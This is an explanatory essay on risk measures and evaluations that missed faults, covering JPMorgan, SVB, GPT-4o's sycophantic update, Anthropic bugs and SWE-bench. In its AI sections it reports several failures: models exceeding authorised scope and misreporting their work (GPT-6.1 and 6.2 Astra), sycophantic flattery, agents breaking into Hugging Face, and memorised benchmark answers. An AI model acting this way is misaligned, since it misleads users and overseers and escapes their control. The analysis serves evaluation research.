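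One way to tell an honest correction from a motivated one is to ask whether the bank would have made the same change if the change had doubled the reported risk. Nobody can observe that directly, but it helps to know whether work on the change began before the breach and how thoroughly anyone tested it. A team can make a motivated correction without being dishonest by picking the lowest of several defensible figures, which tends to be low partly by chance.

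Showing concealment requires different evidence, of what people knew and whom they told, because a bank can announce a bad model or hide losses without changing its model.

### How JPMorgan's risk figure halved

The main accounts of JPMorgan's losses are *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and a report by the bank's own task force. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the perceived risk that companies will default on their debts. The positions were so large that the press nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale.

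In January 2012, the office's VaR went above its limit of $95 million. For four days, it also pushed the bank's total VaR above the bank-wide limit of $125 million. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in that limit to $140 million. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new VaR model, and its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

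The portfolio's net size, measured by the face value of its contracts, roughly tripled over the first quarter to about $157 billion. The lower VaR gave the traders room to expand it without breaching that limit again.

The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The task force found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeller had meant to divide it by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct result would be 10 divided by 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would divide 10 by 210 and give 4.8%.

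The mistake halves every movement, which makes the market look half as volatile and lowers the VaR. It may not explain the whole fall, because the new model also used a different method. JPMorgan returned to the old model in May and corrected the office's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

A full backtest would easily detect an error of this size. If daily results are normally distributed and a bank halves an accurate VaR, losses exceed the new figure on about 12% of days, or about 30 days in 250. That is three times the number of exceptions needed for the red zone. But a new model has no past exceptions to count, and JPMorgan used this one for only about 70 trading days. Its reviewers also did little testing on past data before they approved it.

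A backtest also relies on the bank's record of its daily profits and losses. If traders understate their losses, some exceptions disappear, and an inaccurate model looks more accurate than it is.

### JPMorgan's other limits

VaR was one of several measures that exceeded their limits. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January and April 2012. One measure, which tracked how much the portfolio would lose if the cost of insuring against default rose slightly, was more than 1,000% over its limit by mid-April. Staff thought this limit was out of date and planned to replace it.

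They may have had a point, since a limit designed for a small portfolio can be a poor guide to a large, complicated one. But they kept trading while they waited for a better limit. Early in the year, another measure indicated that the office could lose $6.3 billion in twelve months. A senior risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The actual loss was very close to that figure, although one close forecast does not prove that the measure was reliable.

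With this many red results, the VaR model cannot be the only reason the losses grew. If the VaR had been accurate, managers might have stopped the traders in February, or they might have raised the limit again. The bank had already raised one limit in January, before it changed the model.

On 10 May, JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter, according to the SEC, the American markets regulator. In the quarterly report it filed at the same time, the bank stated that its disclosure controls had been effective at the end of the first quarter. It withdrew that conclusion in the summer, when it corrected its first-quarter results.

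### Motive and concealment at JPMorgan

There is evidence that the new VaR model began as an honest correction. Work on it started in 2011, before the breach, and staff in the investment office believed the old model overstated their risk. JPMorgan also told its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, to expect a large drop in VaR.

The breach then made the change urgent. The task force found that the bank's model reviewers were under pressure to finish, and it saw some evidence that they had rushed and become more willing to overlook the model's practical flaws, such as its reliance on copying by hand. The evidence best supports the view that the bank had a sincere reason to build a new model but approved this one too easily because it had breached its limit. Nobody has shown that the spreadsheet mistake was deliberate.

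The task force worked for the bank, so its findings should be treated with caution. *JPMorgan’s London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013) pointed out that the task force's views on Dimon's responsibility matched what Dimon had already concluded about himself. But the finding about pressure on the reviewers embarrassed JPMorgan, so it is more believable than a finding that excused the bank. The independent Senate investigators were more critical and also connected the new model to the breach. JPMorgan Chase reported that many of the changes its regulators ordered in January 2013 were consistent with the task force's recommendations.

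JPMorgan was less open with investors than with its regulator. In April 2012, it announced the $67 million average without mentioning that it had changed the model. The previous quarter's figure was almost the same, so the omission, whether or not it was intended to mislead, would have led investors who compared the two to conclude wrongly that the office's risk was steady.

The evidence of concealment is stronger for the portfolio's valuation than for the VaR model. Traders have some discretion in valuing rarely traded contracts, and in early 2012 the London traders increasingly chose values that made their losses look smaller. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million and said that some individuals might have been trying to avoid showing the full losses. American prosecutors charged two former employees with hiding losses but dropped the charges in 2017.

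### A longer life for SVB's deposits

SVB served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as they deposited the money they had raised. According to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, about 94% of deposits exceeded the government insurance limit at the end of 2022, compared with 41% at similar banks. SVB had invested much of the money in long-term bonds backed by mortgages.

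Such bonds carry little risk of default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. Their duration measures the size of that loss. The bonds that SVB planned to hold until they matured had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point would cut their value by about 6%.

Banks use two main measures of this risk. Net interest income (NII) is the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, and banks usually forecast it for the next year. Economic value of equity (EVE) is the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. To measure long-term risk, a bank calculates how much its EVE would change if interest rates suddenly rose or fell.

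The calculation needs an assumption about how long deposits will stay. Customers can withdraw most of them at any time, but many leave their money in place for years at little or no interest. Those deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, because it would have to pay more to borrow the money elsewhere. The longer a bank assumes cheap deposits will stay, the more they offset its bond losses in the calculation.

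Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets with a duration of four years, $90 million of deposits, and an EVE of $10 million. Under its risk limit, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates must not cut EVE by more than 15%.

| | Deposits last two years | Deposits last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of assets | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Fall in the value of deposits owed | $1.8 million | $2.7 million |
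| Fall in EVE | $2.2 million (22%) | $1.3 million (13%) |
| Result against a 15% limit | Red | Green |

The bank has not sold a bond or gained a customer. It has changed its estimate of how customers will behave.

SVB also changed its risk model after breaching its limits. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* notes that the bank had breached its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. An internal chart shows its economic value of equity (EVE) in breach for most of September 2020 to October 2022. In April 2022, SVB used a consultant's study and its own analysis to assume a longer duration for its deposits. The change reduced the reported risk, but according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet".

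The new assumption was a poor fit for the circumstances. Much of the money had arrived recently, so SVB had little history for predicting how long it would stay. Interest rates were also rising fast, so customers moved their money into accounts that paid more. The duration of SVB's deposits fell, although the model assumed a longer duration, and EVE went back over its limit.

Meanwhile, SVB increased its real risk. In March 2022, it began removing hedges, contracts that protected it against rising rates, and by July it had removed the last of those protecting its NII. Managers were more worried that rates would fall and reduce the bank's income. The board's main statement of acceptable risk covered NII but not EVE, and its only test scenario for NII was a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point. Rates rose by more than four points during 2022.

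### SVB's liquidity test

Later that year, SVB changed a second measure, its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank would have enough cash if many customers withdrew their money. In November 2021, Federal Reserve supervisors criticised the test for using unsuitable assumptions, and the bank replaced it. The new test showed a shortfall, which by the end of August 2022 was about $18 billion over a 30-day crisis.

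This replacement made the bank look worse, which is some evidence that it was a real correction, although SVB made it because supervisors insisted. In October, SVB changed how the test estimated two cash needs. The change for promised loans lowered its 30-day requirement by about $8 billion, and the change for payments during the day lowered it by about $5 billion. The bank was also borrowing more and arranging other sources of cash, so it did not rely on the new assumptions alone.

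SVB and its supervisors also described the 30-day gap as an "operational shortfall", meaning that the bank owned enough bonds but had not yet arranged ways to turn them into cash quickly. The description was partly accurate, but a bank facing a run needs cash the same day. The Federal Reserve concluded that the shortfall apparently broke a federal rule and that supervisors should have demanded immediate action.

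In early 2023, supervisors examined the test more closely and found too little support for SVB's assumption that many of the withdrawals in a crisis would come after the first 30 days. In the worst case they considered, another $27 billion would leave in the first month. The actual run was much faster. On 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected to lose over $100 billion more on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning.

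### Motive and concealment at SVB

There is fairly strong evidence that SVB changed its deposit assumption because it wanted a lower figure. The bank had been in breach of the limit for most of the previous year and a half, the new assumption had weak support, and the bank did not regularly check its models against actual results. The Federal Reserve states that SVB made the change to deal with the breach instead of managing the risk.

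SVB's managers may still have made an honest mistake. The bank expected the longer duration of its deposits to offset the longer duration of its bonds, so they seem to have relied on the assumption in running it. They could have believed it because it suited them. The Federal Reserve notes that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and included no risk measures.

The reviewers were more cautious about the motive for the October changes to the liquidity test, and found the managers' intent unclear from SVB's documents and their own interviews with supervisors. The timing is suspicious because the bank was failing the test badly and both changes helped. But banks often revise a test they have just built, and some revisions will happen to lower the requirement. To judge these changes, we would need to know whether SVB had considered and rejected revisions that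 would have raised it.

There is little evidence that SVB hid the changes from supervisors. It discussed the longer deposit duration with them in January 2022, three months before making the change, and they also knew about the new liquidity assumptions. The board's risk committee received reports of the EVE breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew the measure had been over its limit for years. This was a serious failure to inform the board, but it does not prove that managers were hiding the breaches, because a measure left out of the board's risk statement could easily be left out of its reports too.

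### What the supervisors knew and did

The supervisors could also see the failing results. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* mentions an internal report from the end of 2021 that recorded the EVE breach, and a special report from June 2022 that listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital.

| Date | What supervisors knew about interest-rate risk | What they did |
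|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | EVE was over its limit, and SVB tested its assumptions too little | Gave written advice or spoken comments, but made no formal finding |
| January to April 2022 | SVB planned to assume a longer deposit duration and had listed weaknesses in its own modelling | Recorded no concerns and kept the rating satisfactory |
| During 2022 | Rates were rising and EVE was getting worse | Put off a full examination until late 2023 so that they could examine governance and liquidity first |
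| October and November 2022 | SVB's income was falling although its model had predicted a rise | Made a formal finding that the model was unreliable and planned to lower the rating |

SVB failed before the supervisors issued the lower rating. Their November finding came from a simple comparison of forecast and actual net interest income. The economic value of equity (EVE) model was harder to check because nobody can observe a deposit's present value, and it takes years to learn how long customers will stay.

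The satisfactory rating also made a closer look less likely, because supervisors gave more attention to areas with poor ratings. In the earlier examinations, one person reviewed SVB's interest-rate risk and investments, sometimes along with other subjects, in two or three weeks. These light examinations found few serious problems, which helped keep the rating satisfactory and the next examination light.

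A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors had been assertive about the wrong things, concentrating on compliance processes, governance and immaterial risks. The record partly supports this. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, yet supervisors had made no formal finding about its interest-rate models until four months earlier. But SVB's governance did matter, because a board that had asked about EVE might have stopped the bank from removing its hedges.

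In a letter published with the review, the head of supervision at the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" by the bank and also blamed supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. Here too an institution was judging itself, although the staff who wrote the review had not directly supervised SVB. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that they worked with the benefit of hindsight and had less than seven weeks. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2023) also found in its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* that managers had pursued growth without adequate controls.

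The old deposit assumption probably would not have saved SVB. EVE would have stayed over its limit in the spring of 2022, but it had been over the limit repeatedly since 2017, and neither the managers nor the supervisors had treated that as a reason to change the balance sheet. The new assumption brought EVE back within its limit only briefly. EVE was over it for most of the two years before the failure, and SVB had no clear rule about what anyone had to do when a breach lasted that long.

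## GPT-4o, April 2025: good test results against testers' doubts

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too much, a fault known as sycophancy. SVB's own model had shown a danger for years without anyone being required to act on it, but OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy, only some testers' impression that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because test scores and user ratings looked good, and withdrew it within days.

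### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write that one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

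By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the damage quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback did not fully remove the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version the company had just restored. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. A test that compared the April version only with the March one would therefore have understated how sycophantic ChatGPT had become.

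### How separate improvements added up

OpenAI had combined several changes in the April update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

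For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.90 to 0.66. Now suppose engineers make three changes that each add 15 percentage points to approval's weight. Any one of them alone raises it to 35%, and the frank answer still wins by about 0.83 to 0.71, so testing each change separately would reveal nothing wrong. All three together raise it to 65%, and the flattering answer wins by about 0.80 to 0.68.

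*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes a further explanation from OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thought sycophancy probably results when the same person writes a prompt and rates the answer. Someone who has just described their business plan, for example, is a poor judge of whether praise for it is deserved.

### Why the A/B test could not find the fault

The A/B test measured whether people liked the new version. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tried a handful of the best on users. OpenAI released one known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

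If users like a fault, a test of their approval favors candidates that have it. Suppose that 10% of candidates are sycophantic, and that sycophantic candidates beat the old version in 80% of trials while the others do so in 50%. Out of 1,000 candidates, 80 sycophantic ones and 450 others would win. About 15% of the winners would be sycophantic, so a good result raises the probability of the fault from 10% to about 15%. A larger trial would not help, because it would only detect users' preference for flattery more reliably.

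OpenAI had also used the ratings to help train the model. When it then judged the model by ratings, the results partly measured how well the training had worked, much as CrowdStrike's validator confirmed that a rule matched the definition engineers had used to write it.

People could like HH on average in the trial and still complain about it in large numbers after release, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. If one user in a thousand was annoyed enough to complain, that would be ten people in a trial of 10,000 and half a million after release. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person rates an answer within seconds, but the harm from quitting a job on a chatbot's encouragement appears months later.

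An A/B test can be used to look for such a fault if it measures something other than approval. For example, trained reviewers could read a sample of conversations from both groups, without knowing which version produced each one, and count the answers that endorse a bad idea.

### The launch decision

| Stage | Result for the April update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour | Informed it |
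| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | Informed it |
| Safety evaluations, mostly of malicious use | Good enough for the version to reach a user trial | Could block the launch |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | OpenAI gave no results | Mostly tracked progress |
| A/B test | Users liked the new version | Informed it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None existed in the launch process | None |

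OpenAI already knew about the risk of sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of that work had become part of the launch process. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

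OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH had seemed too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

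Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem informally but never put it in a test report. The difference matters because a specific warning is much easier to check. A manager has little to investigate if a tester says only that the model feels strange, but if the tester says that it praises bad ideas, a colleague can give both versions of the model fifty bad ideas that afternoon and compare the answers.

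OpenAI considered holding back an update with good test results because of a few testers' subjective impressions, but decided to launch it. It later called this "the wrong call" and said the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measures. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.

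### How much a vague doubt is worth

That promise makes sense only if testers' doubts are informative. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates with good scores have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10. If they also feel uneasy about 36 of the 90 sound updates, an update that makes them uneasy has an 18% chance of a serious fault. If they feel uneasy about only 9 of the 90, the chance is 47%.

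OpenAI has not published the figures needed to choose between these cases. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, but it did not report how many had worried testers or how those turned out. The April case became public because the testers were right. If they had objected to an earlier update that then worked well, OpenAI would have had no reason to write about it.

Such doubts deserve some scepticism. Lambert notes that models often feel strange before release and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. He estimates that OpenAI had around a hundred or more other signals, most of them favourable. He wonders whether the new version was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal conversations and debate. Research on judgment and statistical rules also gives little general support for letting an expert's impression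 overrule a score.

But OpenAI could also have delayed the launch to investigate. Even an 18% chance of a serious fault justifies a week's delay if a bad release would do more than about five and a half times as much harm as the delay, provided that a week is long enough to find the fault. OpenAI was therefore more clearly wrong not to investigate than to trust its numbers. The testers' unease was a good reason to write another test, even though it was weak evidence that the model was harmful.

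### Sycophancy tests after the rollback

OpenAI added a sycophancy evaluation to its launch process and published results three months later. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an offline test in which models answer a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could provoke a bad response. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, the fast model also gave 69% fewer sycophantic answers to free accounts and 75% fewer to paid ones.

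The offline fall was about 64%, so the two measurements agree fairly well, which suggests that the fixed messages represented real use. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward signal. If it used similar graders for training and testing, both results could miss flattery that the graders do not detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such training may teach a model to flatter people without their noticing, but accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term.

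OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes further tests that the company created in October 2025, including one for emotional reliance. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. Commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

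The main safety chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have no heading for sycophancy. They include tests in which simulated users put pressure on the model in conversations about mental health, and tests of whether it deceives people about coding work or a broken search tool. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy under one of these headings, but readers cannot simply compare the 2025 scores with a matching line in the 2026 card to see whether the fault of April 2025 has returned.

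### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

People gave high ratings to the faulty behavior in the GPT-4o update. Anthropic had a different problem in August 2025, when users complained about Claude's answers and the company's evaluations did not show why. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the infrastructure that ran the model, which had not itself changed.

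The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model until 29 August, when a routine change misdirected more of them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and some were affected much more because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

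The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. Engineers had found a related fault in December 2024 and written a workaround. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to a small group first. It explained that the evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. The first bug, which sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, might have barely changed a benchmark score. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of a benchmark's 500 questions right, but only 40% on the wrong servers. The score would fall by about 0.3 percentage points, while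 chance alone typically moves it by about 1.8.

The first user complaints also looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that had gone wrong. Afterwards, the company developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing error would also affect the test.

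These measures did not prevent a second episode. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 that made its work worse. Again, neither evaluations nor staff's own use reproduced the reported problems at first. One change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after its release.

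Another of the three was a misjudgement about a drop in capability that the tests had detected. Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long Claude thinks so that answers would arrive sooner, knowing that this would make it slightly less capable. Users preferred better answers, and the company reversed the change after about a month. More sensitive tests would not have prevented the mistake, because somebody still had to decide how large a drop was acceptable.

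### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that tests did stop

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and did not always report its actions accurately.

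Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Persistence helps a model finish difficult tasks, but it can also lead the model to exceed what a user has authorised.

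In April 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress. By September 2026, bad results on deception helped stop a flagship release, which is good evidence that behaviour now counts in launch decisions. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep the other half of its 2025 promise, because this model had bad test scores and OpenAI did not have to rely on a tester's unease.

Circumstances also made it easier for OpenAI to be cautious. The company was under heavy scrutiny after its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face during a test in July, and it had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. A company with no recent scandal and a rival about to overtake it might have interpreted the same scores differently.

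OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. That resembles one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The new model may still have been much better than the shelved one, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had refused in September. Scores for all three models on the same test would show which.

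A smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had come out in October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about what blocked it. So OpenAI now measures and reports these behaviours when it releases a model, but a model can improve on the previous version and still not be good enough.

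OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. OpenAI has also arranged for outsiders to examine its tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. In April 2025, a reviewer with that task could have pointed out that OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, without having to decide whether the model felt off.

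## SWE-bench Verified: a test suite that stopped measuring its target

OpenAI had no launch test for the fault that users found in GPT-4o, but it did have a benchmark for how well a model can program on its own. It published that benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, and the whole industry used it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. Many of the problems that models still failed had tests that rejected correct answers, and models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI recommended a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation five months later.

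### Real bugs and hidden tests

Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from GitHub issues, which are reports of bugs or missing features, in 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the issue was fixed, and it has to change the code to resolve the issue.

The model isn't shown the tests that grade its work, and it has to pass all of them. Some failed before the original fix and passed afterwards, so they check whether the model has solved the problem. Others passed both before and after the fix, and they check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

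The tests came with the original fix, and the programmers who wrote them had no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The maintainers retired the setting and added a warning, and the test required that warning word for word. The report didn't mention a warning, so a model had almost no chance of passing.

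OpenAI recruited 93 developers to screen out such problems. Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI dropped any problem in which at least one reviewer reported a serious fault, removing 68.3% of the total. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest, and GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. An easier mix of problems could explain part of the rise, but scores also improved among problems of similar difficulty, so the original scores were probably well below what models could do.

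### A measure of autonomy

OpenAI screened the benchmark partly for safety reasons. In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) had introduced its Preparedness Framework to track and protect against catastrophic risks from its models. One risk category was model autonomy, and the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of that category's Medium level. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for that level. Repairing an unfamiliar program without human help takes many steps, so it is a reasonable but narrow sign of autonomy.

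OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties deployment decisions to such measurements. Under the version adopted in April 2025, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a High capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If evaluations understate a model's capabilities, OpenAI could release it without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's later audits of its coding benchmarks do not report that this happened, and because OpenAI uses several evaluations, one inaccurate score would not necessarily lead to a wrong decision.

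When OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, it also warned that the benchmark might not stay useful, because the problems came from public websites and models trained on internet text had probably seen them.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

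The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one problem load a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a model that gives its function another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description left out. In one case, the original fix dealt with three issues, but the description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

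The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, which were the most likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because this audit did not cover the other 362. Selecting problems by failure also finds tests that are too strict but tends to miss those that are too lenient. If a test accepted wrong answers, o3 would probably have passed it, and the problem would not have been in the audit.

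The faulty tests mattered less when models were weaker. GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 problems in 2024, so the 82 faulty ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95 problems, so the faulty ones could account for up to 86% of its failures. The benchmark became less useful for comparing models, although nobody had changed it, because they had solved most of the problems that could distinguish them.

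### Answers the models had already seen

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called edit_only that the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. The model therefore passed by using information that the problem did not contain, but this does not prove that it had memorised the answer, because a human expert on Django might also have remembered the parameter.

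To get stronger evidence, OpenAI then gave GPT-5 each problem's description, original fix and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced an original fix or exact details of a problem in at least some cases. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. Since GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

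These results are good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, without estimating the size of the effect. Its conclusion that higher scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark is plausible for small differences near 80%. Exposure is a less convincing explanation for the whole rise from 33%.

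Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has also lost confidence in the benchmark and now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### The replacement

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic problems. OpenAI had found fewer leaks in it, and no model could reproduce a complete original fix. But SWE-bench Pro also took its problems and tests from the history of real projects, so it could easily have the same kind of faulty tests. OpenAI didn't publish an audit of those tests until July.

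Meanwhile, the best score on the 731 public problems had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, also used the benchmark to track progress. According to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS validated its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. Matching results are evidence that the two organisations ran the test in the same way, but the results would also match if the test were faulty.

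OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the July audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 problems. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated them and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged problem and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

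This audit also looked for tests that were too lenient. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' 4.1%. This gap is a reason for caution about using AI to check tests, although OpenAI points out that models make such audits much cheaper.

The audit's figures imply that the best model passed at least 105 broken problems, since its score of 80.3% means 587 passes and the engineers counted only 482 sound problems. Lenient tests cannot explain all of these passes, because the engineers named them as the main fault in only about 69 problems. The model must have passed at least 36 problems with some other main fault, such as a strict test or a missing requirement. It may have guessed what the tests wanted, worked it out from the rest of the project, or remembered the original fix. These possibilities have very different implications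 for its ability, but they all count equally toward the score.

### Which errors are dangerous

Whether a benchmark error is dangerous depends on what the developer wants to show. If the developer wants to show that a model cannot yet carry out long projects on its own, a low score is reassuring. Tests that reject correct solutions can then make a dangerous ability look absent, while leaked problems exaggerate the ability and cause a false alarm. If the developer wants to show that the model is good enough to maintain a hospital's software, a high score is reassuring, and leaked problems become the greater danger.

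| Fault in the benchmark | Effect on the score | Claim: "It can't do dangerous work alone" | Claim: "It can do useful work reliably" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct solutions | Too low | False assurance | False alarm |
| Models saw the problems in training | Too high | False alarm | False assurance |
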